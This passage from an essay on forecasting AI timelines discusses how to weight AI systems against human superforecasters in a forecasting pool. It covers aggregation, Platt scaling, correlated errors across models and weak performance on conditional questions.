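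The design would be easy to copy with people. One group could study compute, another benchmarks and a third the use of AI at work. Each would write down its forecast and reasons before meeting the others. The groups would then be drawing on different evidence, unlike a hundred poll respondents who have all read the same report.

### AI systems as members of a pool

AI systems are cheap to add to a pool, and on ordinary questions they now roughly match superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026).

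Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so competes with these systems, disputes how much this means. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the top systems may be partly repackaging prediction-market prices, and notes that forecasts by an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A system that only copies market prices would add no new information to a pool that already includes them.

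*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a forecasting system on 1,610 questions from a prediction market. The system was less accurate than the market price, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the price alone. A forecaster can therefore improve a pool without being its most accurate member, as long as its errors differ enough from those of the other members.

The same researchers found that a simple mean of many runs of their system was hard to beat. Having a language model read the separate forecasts and choose a final number did worse than the mean, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. They got better results by having the model look for disagreements between the runs and search for facts that would settle them.

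They also found that language models give overly cautious forecasts, such as 60% when 85% would be justified. They corrected this with Platt scaling, which they show is a form of extremizing. But when Yuan and colleagues tested a system built on GPT-5.1, Platt scaling worsened its Brier score by 1.7%, while averaging ten runs improved it by 6.6%. The right amount of extremizing evidently varies between systems, so an analyst has to measure it for each one. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots average several forecasts and recalibrate them, but also keep the result between a set minimum and maximum.

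None of this shows that AI systems forecast AI timelines well. Astral Codex Ten describes AI progress as an anomaly where forecasting methods that work elsewhere seem to fail. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one in September. Some experts at the Forecasting Research Institute regard such misses as one large correlated error that may not recur. Others suspect that starting from historical base rates, usually a strength of good forecasters, works badly for AI.

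If people and AI systems share this habit, pooling their forecasts won't correct it. Telling a system to adopt the views of people with short timelines doesn't help either. The institute's experts said the system just raises its estimates on every question about AI, without working out what those views imply.

Timeline questions are also often conditional, for instance on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. When the institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They have probably improved since, but the experts still thought they were worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters.

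A timeline curve also requires consistent answers about many dates, but AI systems often give a later deadline a lower probability than an earlier one. In Yuan and colleagues' test, averaging ten runs cut these inconsistencies by about half. This is a good reason to average several runs, but together they should still count as one member of the pool.

Different AI systems should probably share a vote too. Li and colleagues cite research in which models from different companies made correlated errors at rates above 60%. If the correlation between their errors were 0.6, ten systems would provide about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. In a pool of three people and ten AI systems with equal votes, the systems would have 77% of the weight, far more than the information they add justifies.

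Their short-range skill makes AI systems useful for the near end of a timeline, such as forecasts of next year's revenue or computing capacity, where their accuracy is easy to check. But they have no track record on dates decades away. Researchers could get evidence without waiting by training a system only on old text and asking it to forecast the years that followed. If it predicted the pace of technology well over several decades, that would be a reason to give its successors more weight on dates like 2042.
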